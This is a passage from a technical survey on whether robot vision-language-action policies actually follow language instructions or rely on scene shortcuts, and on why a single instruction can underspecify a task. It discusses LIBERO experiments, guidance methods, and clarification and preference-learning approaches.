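The inequality holds because the remaining uncertainty can't be negative. Mutual information is symmetric, so $I(L; a \mid v)$ is also how much the words reveal about the action beyond what the picture does. If each scene in the corpus comes with only one instruction, the bound is zero. The picture and the words together then predict the recorded action no better than the picture alone, and a policy can reach the lowest possible imitation loss without using the words.

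Lian and colleagues argue that in most robot datasets the scene nearly determines the instruction, because an operator usually records one task many times in a fixed scene. For example, a picture with a cabinet in it is almost always paired with the instruction "open the cabinet".

Their conclusion that this prevents a model from learning any further dependence on language is too strong. When the bound is zero, a policy that obeys the words and a policy that recognises the scene fit the recordings equally well, so the loss can't favour either. Training may produce either one, depending on the network, its pretraining and which cue is easier to learn. The bound is also only an upper limit. If operators phrase the same task in twenty ways, $H(L \mid v)$ is well above zero, but the differences in wording don't affect what the arm should do.

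### Policies that never saw an instruction

To test the argument, Lian and colleagues trained policies with the instruction hidden. On 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, a policy without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials, while a policy of the same design with instructions succeeded in 47.8%. The policy without instructions did better on six tasks that involved closing a door or drawer (54.0% against 50.3%), but much worse on four tasks that involved moving an object off a plate (42.0% against 58.5%).

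They also trained both versions on all four LIBERO suites.

| LIBERO suite | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene has one task. The Goal suite uses the same arrangement of bowls, stove and drawer for several tasks, such as putting the bowl in the drawer or on the stove.

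The 9.8% success rate is about what we would expect by chance. Each suite has ten tasks. If all ten start from the same arrangement, and a policy without instructions completes at most one task per episode, its probabilities of completing each task add up to at most 1. Its average success rate is then at most 10%, whether it always does the same task or picks one at random. The policy tested without instructions therefore seems to have completed some task in almost every episode, but its input didn't indicate which one the test required.

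These experiments show that a policy can succeed without the words on three of the suites, but not that a policy trained with the words ignores them. For their key evidence, Lian and colleagues trained policies on two varied collections of real-robot data and tested them in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the training data. The policy without instructions succeeded in almost no trials, but the ordinary version succeeded in 55.2%, so the words probably made a large difference. The words also mattered in training, where hiding them raised the action loss from 0.08 to 0.13.

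A more direct test is to give a trained policy a different instruction in the same scene.

### Asking for a different object

Jiang and colleagues did this in LIBERO-Object, where every task is to pick up a named object and put it in a basket. Each of the ten scenes contains six objects. In a scene where the training instruction was to pick up the ketchup, they replaced "ketchup" with the name of each of the other five objects in turn. All five were visible, within reach and included in the training set. They ran a similar test on a real robot, using six scenes with six objects each.

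| Setting and policy | Went for the requested object | Completed the requested task | Went for the old target | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation, Fast-WAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
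| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

With the original instructions, the same four policies had succeeded in more than 98% of the simulated trials. Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA are also trained to predict video, but this didn't help them here.

The words did have some effect. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random, unrelated sentence, $\pi_{0.5}$'s success at the original LIBERO-Object tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%, and LingBot-VA's fell from 99.6% to 49.2%. When they replaced only the object names with random nouns, $\pi_{0.5}$ still succeeded in 96.6% of trials, so its success apparently depended more on a familiar kind of sentence than on the right noun.

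When given random sentences on LIBERO-Goal, the four policies had success rates between 4.0% and 12.0%, close to the 10% expected of a policy that can't tell the tasks apart. With random nouns, $\pi_{0.5}$ still succeeded in 81.5% of Goal trials. The verbs and prepositions may have been enough to identify some of the tasks. The list of nouns to replace also left out "stove", so an instruction to put the bowl on the stove would still have included the right destination.

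Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the network's internal vectors still carry the new target's name. They averaged the vectors for the words of the instruction and trained a linear classifier to identify the requested object from the average. The classifier was almost always right for both $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7, so the network does not simply lose the name. The test is easy to pass, though, because the name was in the input at those same positions. A classifier can identify "milk" from the vector for the word "milk" even if the network has not connected the word to the carton in the picture.

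They also used attention strength to estimate how much each kind of input contributes to $\pi_{0.5}$'s actions. On LIBERO, instruction tokens accounted for 25.6% to 27.9%, less than the largest contributor. This share alone can't explain the failures either, since one word is enough to choose between two cups.

### The object's usual place

An arm that goes to the wrong object may still be responding to the instruction. In the LIBERO-Object demonstrations, each target object is always in the same place, which is one of two fixed positions. A policy can therefore learn to reach for a certain spot when the instruction says "butter", without learning to find the butter.

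In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish this *instruction shortcut* from the *scene shortcut*, in which the arm carries out the scene's usual task regardless of the request. They looked for cases that would tell the two apart and found five in which the old target, the requested object and that object's usual place were in three different locations. They recorded where the gripper first closed for each of six VLAs.

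| Policy | Episodes | At the old target's place | At the requested object's usual place | On the requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| $\pi_0$ | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The gripper first closed on the requested object in only 2 of 1,000 episodes. The test is hard by design, because neither shortcut leads to the right object. The result also shows that sensitivity to language isn't enough. Changing the request almost always changed where $\pi_0$ reached, but the robot went to a place where the object used to be.

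By a similar information bound, once the instruction is given, the picture can add no more information about where to reach than the demonstrations leave uncertain. If the butter was in the same place in every demonstration of "pick up the butter", that uncertainty is zero, and imitation does not train the policy to look for the butter.

Zhang and colleagues also used the Position test of LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters LIBERO's scenes and instructions. This test keeps the original instruction but swaps the requested object with another one. Five of the six policies closed the gripper at the object's old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself. The sixth, $\pi_{0.5}$, closed it there in 121 of 200 episodes but reached the moved object in 42.

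### Blocking one route at a time in $\pi_{0.5}$

Those 42 successes suggest that $\pi_{0.5}$ has some ability to find an object from its name, but that the instruction shortcut usually overrides it. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by blocking parts of the network.

In $\pi_{0.5}$, the instruction can affect the movement in two ways. Information from the instruction can enter the vectors for the image patches, which the part of the network that generates actions then uses. That part can also use the instruction directly. Both connections work through attention, so the researchers could switch off either one by setting the relevant attention weights to zero, without changing the picture or the instruction.

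They repeated the test with swapped objects, using a stricter count that left out reaches in two of the five tasks. In those two, the moved object stood at the other fixed position, where an arm could go out of habit. By this count, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. With the route through the image blocked, it never did. With the direct route blocked, it reached the object in 64 episodes, and task completions rose from 15 to 81. Completions can outnumber reaches because they include the two tasks left out of the stricter count. With both routes blocked, it reached the object in only 4 episodes.

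So the words help $\pi_{0.5}$ find the moved object through the image, while the direct route pulls the arm towards the old place. In the unaltered scenes, the gripper still closed on the right object in 199 of 200 episodes when the direct route was blocked. Both routes lead to the same spot in those scenes, so the problem doesn't show up in ordinary success rates.

In another test, the researchers gave the action generator an instruction for a different object while the image patches kept the original instruction. When the original target was the orange juice, the gripper first closed at the other object's usual place in 16 of 50 episodes. It never went there when the action generator received the original instruction or no instruction.

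The finding doesn't extend to $\pi_0$. By the strict count, $\pi_0$ never reached the moved object with either route blocked, so it may lack the ability that the shortcut overrides in $\pi_{0.5}$.

### Conflicting results for the same policy

The two studies' results for $\pi_{0.5}$ seem to conflict. When given a new request in an old scene, the model went for the old target in 86.5% of Jiang and colleagues' trials, but in only 18% of Zhang and colleagues', where it mostly went to the requested object's usual place.

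The checkpoint is probably not the reason. Zhang and colleagues used the LIBERO version of $\pi_{0.5}$ that Physical Intelligence released. Jiang and colleagues took their implementation from the company's public repository and trained their own version of a model only when no public LIBERO checkpoint existed.

The choice of scenes could explain part of the difference. With only two fixed positions, the requested object's usual place is often where the old target is. An arm that follows the instruction shortcut goes to the old target and looks as if it ignored the instruction. Zhang and colleagues excluded such cases, while Jiang and colleagues tried every other object in every scene.

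But this overlap can't explain everything. Jiang and colleagues tried all 50 combinations of scene and new target, so their trials should include the five combinations that Zhang and colleagues used. When Zhang and colleagues tested those five, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached for the usual place, which held a third object, 78.5% of the time. If it had done the same for Jiang and colleagues, about 8% of all their trials would have gone to a third object. At most 0.5% did, because the old target and the requested object together account for 99.5%.

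The remaining difference may come from what each study measured. Zhang and colleagues recorded only where the gripper first closed, whereas Jiang and colleagues recorded a committed approach or attempt, and whether the arm finished the task. The two studies could therefore score an arm differently if it first closes on the wrong object and then tries the old target. Scoring the same episodes both ways would show whether the measures explain the difference.

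The studies also differ on whether $\pi_{0.5}$ attends to the requested object. Jiang and colleagues show an example in which the request changes from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the object's name stays on the tomato sauce. Zhang and colleagues found that attention from the name followed most objects when they moved, but not the BBQ sauce. Jiang and colleagues' example may therefore be less representative than it seems.

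Both studies found that $\pi_{0.5}$ seldom picks up the object that the new instruction names. Another benchmark, LIBERO-CF, pairs LIBERO's scenes with alternative instructions that the robot could carry out. On its Object tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that $\pi_{0.5}$ reached the requested object in only 7.4% of episodes.

### Rewarding actions that depend on the words

Lian and colleagues propose a training objective to counter the scene shortcut. Their starting point is the log-ratio

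$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid v, L)}{p(a \mid v)} = \log p(L \mid a, v) - \log p(L \mid v),$$

where $p(a \mid v)$ is the probability of the action given only the picture. Suppose the picture alone gives the blue cup a probability of 0.3, and the command "put the blue cup on the shelf" raises this to 0.9. The ratio is 3 and its logarithm is about 1.1. For a policy that ignores the words, the ratio is always 1 and the logarithm is zero, so raising the log-ratio should make the action depend on the instruction.

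To estimate both probabilities with one network, LangForce adds 64 learned tokens, called queries, and sends only their vectors to the part that generates actions. Each token in the backbone can read only the tokens before it. When the order is picture, queries, instruction, the queries contain information from the picture alone. When the order is picture, instruction, queries, they contain information from both. Training minimises

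$$0.7\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{both}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{picture}} - 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLR}}.$$

The first two terms are flow-matching losses for predicting the recorded action with each version of the queries. The last term is meant to be the log-ratio, and training is designed to increase it. At run time, the robot uses only the version with the instruction.

The derivation requires the last term to reward actions for depending on the words, but in practice it doesn't. The term compares how well the network predicts the instruction from the picture and the queries with how well it does so from the picture alone. But the queries it uses have access only to the picture, so they can't add any information about the instruction. The term could still help in other ways, for example by preserving the backbone's language ability. After ordinary robot training, the backbone answered a written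 mathematics problem with gibberish, while the LangForce version could still solve it.

Some part of the method improves success rates. The average success rate on SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 57.5% with the queries alone and to 66.5% with the full objective. On RoboCasa it rose from 47.8% to 52.6%, and on LIBERO-Goal from 97.4% to 99.4%.

In the most relevant test, a real robot had to pick up one of four vegetables. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the ordinary version in 71. The researchers had recorded 100 demonstrations for each vegetable in the same scene, so using the words already helped the policies fit the training data. None of these tests used an instruction to get a new object in a scene that had only one target in training, which is the case where the policies failed in Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

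### Changing the movement as the policy generates it

Other methods leave the trained policy alone and adjust its output. In flow matching, the network repeatedly predicts a direction $v$ (here a velocity, not the picture) in which to change a noisy action. Counterfactual action guidance, or CAG, also computes the direction $v_\varnothing$ that the network would predict without an instruction, and exaggerates the difference:

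$$\tilde v = v + w\,(v - v_\varnothing).$$

This strengthens everything the instruction does, including the instruction shortcut. Zhang and colleagues' own method, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), treats the two routes separately. Let $v_g$ be the change in $v$ caused by the route through the image and $v_d$ the change caused by the direct route, each measured by blocking that route. PSG uses

$$\tilde v = v + 5v_g - v_d.$$

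Suppose the butter has moved from the left to the right, and positive numbers mean right. The network predicts $v = -1$, the image route contributes $v_g = 0.5$ and the direct route contributes $v_d = -1.2$. If the two effects add up, the prediction without an instruction is $-1 - 0.5 + 1.2 = -0.3$. With $w = 1$, CAG gives $-1.7$ and pushes the arm further to the left. PSG gives $-1 + 2.5 + 1.2 = 2.7$ and turns the arm towards the butter.

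Similarly, when the alphabet soup was moved, CAG reduced the number of episodes in which $\pi_{0.5}$ reached it from 21 of 50 to 5. When the gripper first closed, it was usually on the butter that now stood in the soup's old place.

The following success rates come from Zhang and colleagues. LIBERO-PRO's Position test moves the objects, and its Task test changes the instruction but not the scene. RSS, a method that requires further training, combines guidance with more varied instructions.

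| Policy | Original LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO Position | LIBERO-PRO Task | LIBERO-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.7% | 31.7% | 29.6% | 12.3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ with CAG | 87.7% | 29.6% | 32.1% | 17.9% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ with PSG | 95.2% | 44.7% | 34.3% | 18.2% |
| RSS | 96.6% | 46.1% | 37.1% | not measured |

PSG clearly improves performance when objects are moved and reduces it only slightly on the original tasks. It helps much less when the instruction changes, and even the best policy in the table fails in most of the altered episodes. Not all of these failures are due to language. No method succeeded in six of the twenty Goal and Spatial tasks of the Position test, although $\pi_{0.5}$ and PSG often reached the target in five of those six.

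PSG's largest gain was on the Object suite of the Position test, where success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the weights 5 and 1 partly using tasks from this suite. On episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting state with those used to choose the weights, success rose from 13.9% to 28.2%, which is a fairer estimate of the gain.

PSG also depends on an ability the policy already has. With $\pi_0$, the robot reached the target 6 times in 500 episodes and completed no tasks. With $\pi_{0.5}$, PSG didn't help with the swapped BBQ sauce, whose name doesn't draw the model's attention to the right bottle. When the target was more than 30 centimetres from its old place, PSG raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s rate of reaching it from 24% to 50%, but task success only from 6% to 13%.

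### Making the scene a less reliable cue

Another approach is to stop the policy from learning the scene shortcut. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) distinguish visual information that the task requires, such as where the bowl is, from irrelevant cues that happen to predict the task. They trained policies on two LIBERO-Spatial tasks, each recorded from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles so that a policy that relied on them would do the wrong task.

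Policies trained on the same data differed greatly. SmolVLA, one of the smallest, never took this shortcut. When the researchers replaced its pretrained backbone with PaliGemma, the one used in $\pi_0$, it became the most susceptible of the variants. A version with Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best general benchmark scores of the backbones tested, also took the shortcut often. The training data alone therefore doesn't determine whether a policy ignores the words, which is another reason not to treat the information bound as a prediction. But SmolVLA does take other shortcuts. It went to the old target's place in 167 of Zhang and colleagues' 200 episodes.

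Gerigk and colleagues' remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the image vectors. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}.$$

The classifier learns to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$. Training reverses the sign of this term's gradient for the part of the network that processes images, so that part learns to increase the classifier's error. The image vectors keep changing in whatever way currently increases that error, so the instruction becomes the more consistent indicator of which task to do. Removing all information about the task from the images would be impossible when the camera angles differ greatly, and the method doesn't aim to do so.

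Gerigk and colleagues report that scrubbing makes several VLAs more robust in simulation and on a real robot, and often eliminates the visual shortcut. It may be less effective against the instruction shortcut. The words already determine where a policy such as $\pi_0$ reaches, so making it rely on them more wouldn't by itself teach it to look for the object.

Lian and colleagues think the long-term solution is to change the data by recording several tasks in the same scene, so that the picture no longer reveals the instruction. With two equally common tasks per scene, the words can add at most 1 bit of information, up from zero, and with ten they can add at most 3.3 bits. LIBERO-Goal provides some evidence that this works, because its policies had demonstrations of several tasks in one scene and their success depended heavily on the instruction. Researchers can also expand an existing dataset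 with counterfactual examples, which pair a recorded scene with a different instruction and the actions that would carry it out. Jiang and colleagues mention CAST, which does this for robot navigation.

Several tasks per scene would not be enough if each object always stood in the same place. A policy could then learn one destination for each sentence and do well on every familiar scene, as the $\pi$ policies do. The demonstrations would have to vary the request within the same scene, so that the policy needs the word "butter" to succeed, and also vary the object's position under the same request, so that it needs to locate the butter.

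## Why can one instruction fail to specify a task?

A robot could respond correctly to every word of an instruction and still put away the wrong cup, because the instruction may leave out something the robot needs. At least four things can be missing.

| What is missing | Example with a red and a blue cup on the table | What it concerns | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reading the speaker means | "Put the cup on the shelf" | Intent | The speaker |
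| A preference | "Put a cup on the shelf", when the speaker would rather keep the blue one at hand | Intent | The speaker |
| A fact | "Put the empty cup on the shelf", when the camera can't see into either cup | Knowledge of the scene | A better view |
| A method | "Put the red cup on the shelf", when the arm tips over every cup it lifts | Ability | Practice or a demonstration |

"The cup" refers to one particular cup, so the command has two readings when there are two cups on the table. "A cup" has one reading, and either cup fits it. The speaker may still care which cup the robot takes, how gently it sets the cup down and whether it moves a vase to make room. In the last two examples, the speaker has stated the goal, but the robot lacks a fact or a skill.

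Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) use different categories in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*. They complain that many papers use "ambiguity" for any lack of information, and they reserve the word for expressions with two or more interpretations. They use "vagueness" for concepts without a precise boundary, such as "thoroughly" in "Clean this table thoroughly". "Gently" is also vague, so a speaker can mention a preference without fully specifying it. Their third category, uncertainty, covers both a toy car that the robot can't see and a mess that it may be unable to clean. It seems better to separate these, because a robot can find the car by moving its camera but can't learn to clean that way.

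*Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) distinguishes semantic uncertainty (which objects matter and what counts as success), metric uncertainty (where the objects are) and functional uncertainty (which physical interactions would help). *CLARA* (2023) classifies commands as clear, ambiguous or infeasible.

### Telling missing intent from missing ability

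*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a system that tries to choose the right remedy. In one task, a robot arm has to put a green cup into one of two bins, marked "clean" and "dirty". Given a command such as "move the cup to a bin", the system samples ten possible movements from its policy and predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes these outcomes and estimates how well each description fits the command. It can also choose "none of the above".

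The system then shortlists every option whose probability exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold using 80 examples with known answers, so that the shortlist should contain every correct option at least 85% of the time. If the shortlist has one movement, the arm carries it out. If it has several options, the robot asks the user a question. If it has only "none of the above", a person guides the arm, and the system learns from the recorded corrections.

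An earlier method, which always picked the movement that seemed to fit best, improved success with the cup by 45% on clear commands but only 15% on ambiguous ones. Asking questions improved success on ambiguous commands by a further 15%. Each condition had only 20 trials, so these figures are rough. People also had to intervene less, controlling the arm for about 6% of the steps in the cup task (counting each question as one step), compared with 10% when a person watched and intervened at will.

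### Measuring the uncertainty that remains

Entropy can measure how much an instruction leaves open. Let $G$ be the task that the speaker has in mind, $L$ the instruction and $o$ the robot's observation. If the robot gives each possible task $g$ the probability $p(g \mid L, o)$, the remaining uncertainty is

$$H(G \mid L, o) = -\sum_g p(g \mid L, o)\,\log_2 p(g \mid L, o).$$

For "put the cup on the shelf", with both cups equally likely, this is

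$$-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 1 \text{ bit},$$

which is as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question can resolve. If the speaker puts away the red cup nine times out of ten, and the robot has a record of this, the uncertainty is about 0.47 bits. If the speaker says "the red cup", it is zero. But suppose the speaker also wants the cup in one of four places on the shelf, all equally likely. There are then eight possible tasks and 3 bits of uncertainty, and the word "red" removes only one of them.

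Robots already use this measure to manage conversations. The robot in *Augmenting Knowledge through Statistical, Goal-oriented Human-Robot Dialog* (2019) encourages the user to restate the whole request in one sentence when the entropy exceeds a threshold. The method in *A Model-Agnostic Approach for Semantically Driven Disambiguation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) calculates how much each question would reduce the entropy and asks the one that would reduce it most. If the red cup and the blue cup are both empty, asking about colour would remove 1 bit of entropy, while asking about fullness would remove none.

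$H(G \mid L, o)$ differs from Lian and colleagues' $H(L \mid v)$, the uncertainty about the sentence once the picture is known. Recording several tasks in each scene raises $H(L \mid v)$ but does not reduce $H(G \mid L, o)$ when the words don't identify the cup.

Entropy reflects uncertainty from missing intent or missing facts, but not a lack of ability. A better view can lower it by changing $o$, but a robot that drops every cup may already be certain of its task. Low entropy also doesn't mean that the robot is right. If it gives the red cup a probability of 0.99, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, even if the speaker wants the blue one. Entropy also doesn't depend on how serious a mistake would be, so it is the same for two cheap cups as for a cheap cup and an heirloom if the probabilities are the same.

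### Why speakers leave things out

Leaving things out is usually sensible. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) describes conversation as a cooperative activity in which people give as much information as the current purpose requires. He compares it to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. One of his maxims is to be brief.

Hearers fill in the rest by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by says, "There is a garage round the corner." The driver can infer that the passer-by thinks the garage may be open and have petrol to sell, because otherwise the remark would be irrelevant. Hearers do this with requests too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out, someone asked "Could you close the door?" usually closes it instead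 of answering "Yes".

Grice says a hearer works out what the speaker left unsaid partly from the ordinary meaning of the words, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that both people have all of this available and know that they do. This assumption can easily be false when the hearer is a robot. If the speaker washed the red cup before the camera was on, "put the cup on the shelf" may be informative enough for another person in the room but ambiguous to the robot.

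An instruction can also leave out parts of a task because specifying everything takes effort. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) notes that people who teach robots have limited working memory, so they attend closely to some features of a task and leave others underspecified. In its example, after the teaching, the robot is confident about how to treat a laptop but unsure how far to stay from the person.

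The number of preferences also grows quickly when features interact. A speaker may like the red cup on the shelf, but not next to the red vase. *Preference Discovery in Large Product Lines* (2021) estimates that people would have to comment on $\binom{N}{k}^2$ pairs of effects to state their preferences in advance. If this means $N$ options taken $k$ at a time, ten options taken in pairs would require 2,025 comments. The paper also cites an argument by Larkin and Simon that experts turn their knowledge into fast reactions, which are hard to explain. For example, someone may see at once that a shelf looks wrong without being able to explain why.

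An instruction can fail to specify a task because the person giving it hasn't yet formed a preference. According to *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), consumers often need experience to discover what they value. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2011) describes people forming preferences as they learn what is available. It recommends showing them an example and letting them respond with remarks such as "I like this but cheaper".

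These papers are about shopping and software, but the same thing could easily happen with a shelf. The speaker may not realize he cares where the cup goes until he sees it in front of a photograph. He had no such preference when he gave the command, so he couldn't have included it. It would also be misleading to say that the robot was uncertain about the task he had in mind, because he hadn't yet decided part of it.

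### Instructions and descriptions of what is valued

A speaker can tell a listener which action to take or describe what makes an action good. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares the two in a mushroom-picking game. There are nine kinds of mushroom, each with a colour and a pattern. Each colour or pattern has a value between −2 and 2, and the reward for a mushroom is the sum of its two values. The listener doesn't know the values and has to pick one of three mushrooms in each patch.

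A guide who knows what each feature is worth can give an instruction, such as to take the spotted red mushroom, or a description, such as that blue is worth −2. A listener who takes instructions literally picks the named mushroom if it is in the patch and otherwise picks at random. A description doesn't name a mushroom, but it can help in any patch that contains the feature it describes.

Suppose the listener will visit $n$ patches, and the guide can see only the first. Sumers and colleagues write the average usefulness of an utterance $u$ as

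$$U(u) = \frac{1}{n}\,U_{\text{present}}(u) + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)U_{\text{future}}(u),$$

where $U_{\text{present}}$ is the expected reward in the patch that the guide can see and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the expected reward in an unknown patch.

For example, an instruction might be worth 2 in the present patch and 0.5 in a future one, while a description is worth 1.5 and 1.2. With one patch, the instruction is better, by 2 to 1.5. With four patches, the instruction averages $0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.875$ and the description averages 1.275. In simulations over all 84 possible patches, instructions were also best for a single choice, and descriptions were better when the listener had to make many choices alone.

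People chose their words in much the same way. Sumers and colleagues had 99 participants advise tourists who would visit one, two or four patches. Participants mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those visiting two or four, and 96 of the participants used both.

The researchers then used the 2,772 utterances to test different listeners. One simply took each utterance literally. Another considered every possible set of feature values $w$ and calculated how likely a helpful guide would be to choose the utterance $u$ if those were the true values. It also allowed for not knowing how many patches the guide had in mind:

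$$p(w \mid s, u) \propto \sum_n p(u \mid w, s, n)\,p(n)\,p(w),$$

where $s$ is the patch that the guide could see. In future patches, the literal listener earned an average reward of 0.79 and the listener that reasoned about the guide earned 0.94. Versions that assumed a fixed number of patches earned 0.83 and 0.91, so wrong assumptions about a speaker's purpose can waste some of the information in his words.

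In the cup example, "put the red cup on the shelf" can fully specify today's task but be little help tomorrow, when the table has a green cup and a white one. The speaker may have chosen the red cup because it was clean, because it was light or because he likes red. "I keep the clean cups on the shelf" would specify the task on both days.

The mushroom game was much simpler than a kitchen. Participants picked their advice from drop-down menus, the listeners already had the meanings of all the words, and each choice took a single step. The guides also had a complete list of what was valuable, which people rarely have for their own kitchens.

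### Would a longer instruction be enough?

A more detailed instruction would often be enough. If the speaker wants the red cup and has only forgotten to say so, adding the word "red" removes all the uncertainty about which cup they mean. A system that handles corrections may be unnecessary in such cases.

A longer instruction works less well when the speaker has to guess which details the robot will get wrong. The speaker could tell it to set the cup down gently, leave the vase alone and keep the handle facing out, but most of these details would be unnecessary for a robot that would have got them right anyway. Grice suggests that too much information can also mislead, because hearers may look for a reason behind it. Someone told to carry "the red cup, which is china" might reasonably conclude that the cup needs special care. Co-Reyes and colleagues add that a person may not want to provide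 the full information, or may not have it.

The agent also has to use all the extra details. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *What Prompts Don't Say* that specifying every requirement in a prompt for a language model did not consistently help, because the models had a limited ability to follow instructions and requirements could conflict. Newer models may well handle long prompts better, but when requirements really conflict, as in a request to put the cup away quickly and without the slightest noise, the speaker still has to decide whether speed or silence matters more.

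### Can the agent assume the usual meaning?

An agent can also fill a gap in an instruction with whatever most people would want. Artzi and Zettlemoyer's route follower did this when it took "the chair" to mean the nearer one in front. Language models have many of these useful defaults. Yang and colleagues found that models could infer unspecified requirements by default 41.1% of the time.

But this behaviour was fragile. Underspecified prompts were twice as likely as fully specified ones to give worse results after the model or prompt changed, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. A user who relies on an unstated default may therefore have to recheck the results after every update.

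A default can be wrong for some speakers even if it never changes. If 70% of speakers who say "the cup" in a certain kind of scene mean the red one, a robot that always chooses red is wrong for the other 30%. More data on the average speaker would make the 70% estimate more precise but wouldn't help the robot identify the exceptions. Data on this speaker's habits could help, but then the robot would be supplementing the single instruction with information from earlier occasions.

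Yuan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a robot to put a block into the hole on the side of his dominant hand. The robot can't tell from the instruction or the holes which hand that is. If all ten movements sampled from the robot's policy go to the right-hand hole, a vision-language model tends to choose one of them with too much confidence, even though the policy's tendency to go right is not evidence that the user is right-handed.

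The researchers therefore have the model list possible hidden intents $\theta$ before it scores the options $y$:

$$p(y \mid L) = \sum_\theta p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta \mid L).$$

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the user being right-handed and 0.1 to the user being left-handed. If the user is left-handed, none of the ten movements is correct, so "none of the above" gets a probability of 0.1 instead of almost nothing. Whether the robot then asks a question depends on its threshold. This makes it explicit that the default of right-handedness is a guess, but doesn't establish which hand the user prefers.

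### Learning the steps that a sentence omits

A system can learn from experience to fill some gaps in an instruction. "Open control panel" names a goal but none of the three clicks it takes in Windows 2000 (Start, Settings, Control Panel). The 2009 system that learned from help articles was designed for text that described every click, so it could hardly deal with such high-level instructions. Branavan, Zettlemoyer and Barzilay (2010), in *Reading Between the Lines*, extended it to learn the missing steps.

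During training, the new system records what happens after each click and builds a partial model of Windows. It uses this model to look ahead when choosing a click. For each state that a click could lead to, it calculates the highest reward it could reach through that state, how many steps this would take and the average reward it has received there. For example, if it once clicked Start and then Settings and found a Control Panel icon, looking ahead can lead it to click Start again when the text mentions the control panel. Training adjusts the weights of these features along with those of the policy's other features.

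The researchers tested the system on 60 new help articles with about one high-level instruction each. These high-level instructions required an average of 3.11 commands each.

| System | High-level instructions carried out | Commands correct | Whole articles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2009 system | 2.2% | 2.1% | 0% |
| With a learned model of Windows | 61.5% | 41.9% | 28.3% |
| With a model built from random clicks | not reported | 15% | 4.6% |
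| With a learned model and annotated actions | 49.2% | 35.7% | 33.3% |

High-level instructions often come near the start of an article, and if the system gets one wrong, it can't complete the steps that follow. This makes the share of correct commands lower than the share of correct high-level instructions.

The learned model was far more useful than one of the same size built from random clicks, because the system explored parts of Windows that the articles mentioned. Training with annotated actions made performance on high-level instructions worse. Branavan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration, since a learner given the right clicks sees less of what other clicks would do.

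In these cases, the instruction specified the goal and left out only the method. If the instruction were instead "change the desktop background", the system could learn from experience how to open the right window, but not whether the user wanted a picture of mountains or a plain blue screen.

The same limit applies to the robot arm. Suppose one user wants the red cup on the shelf and another wants the blue one, and both type "put the cup on the shelf". The cups weigh the same and slip in the same way for both users. If $E$ is everything the robot learns by practising with the cups, $E$ is equally likely whichever cup the user wants, so

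$$H(G \mid L, o, E) = H(G \mid L, o).$$

The robot may become very good at moving either cup and still have 1 bit of uncertainty about which one to move.

This argument doesn't apply if the experience includes evidence about the user. The robot might notice that the user always drinks from the blue cup, or he might press a "bad" button, as in Suhr and Artzi's game. Even the arrangement of the kitchen can reflect what people like. In all these cases, the information about the user's preference ultimately comes from a person's choices or reactions.

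### Goal images and demonstrations

Some preferences are easier to show than to describe. A photograph of the finished shelf can specify the cup, its position and the direction of its handle. Liu and colleagues note that images can make the target objects, spatial relations and desired outcome more explicit than a short sentence can.

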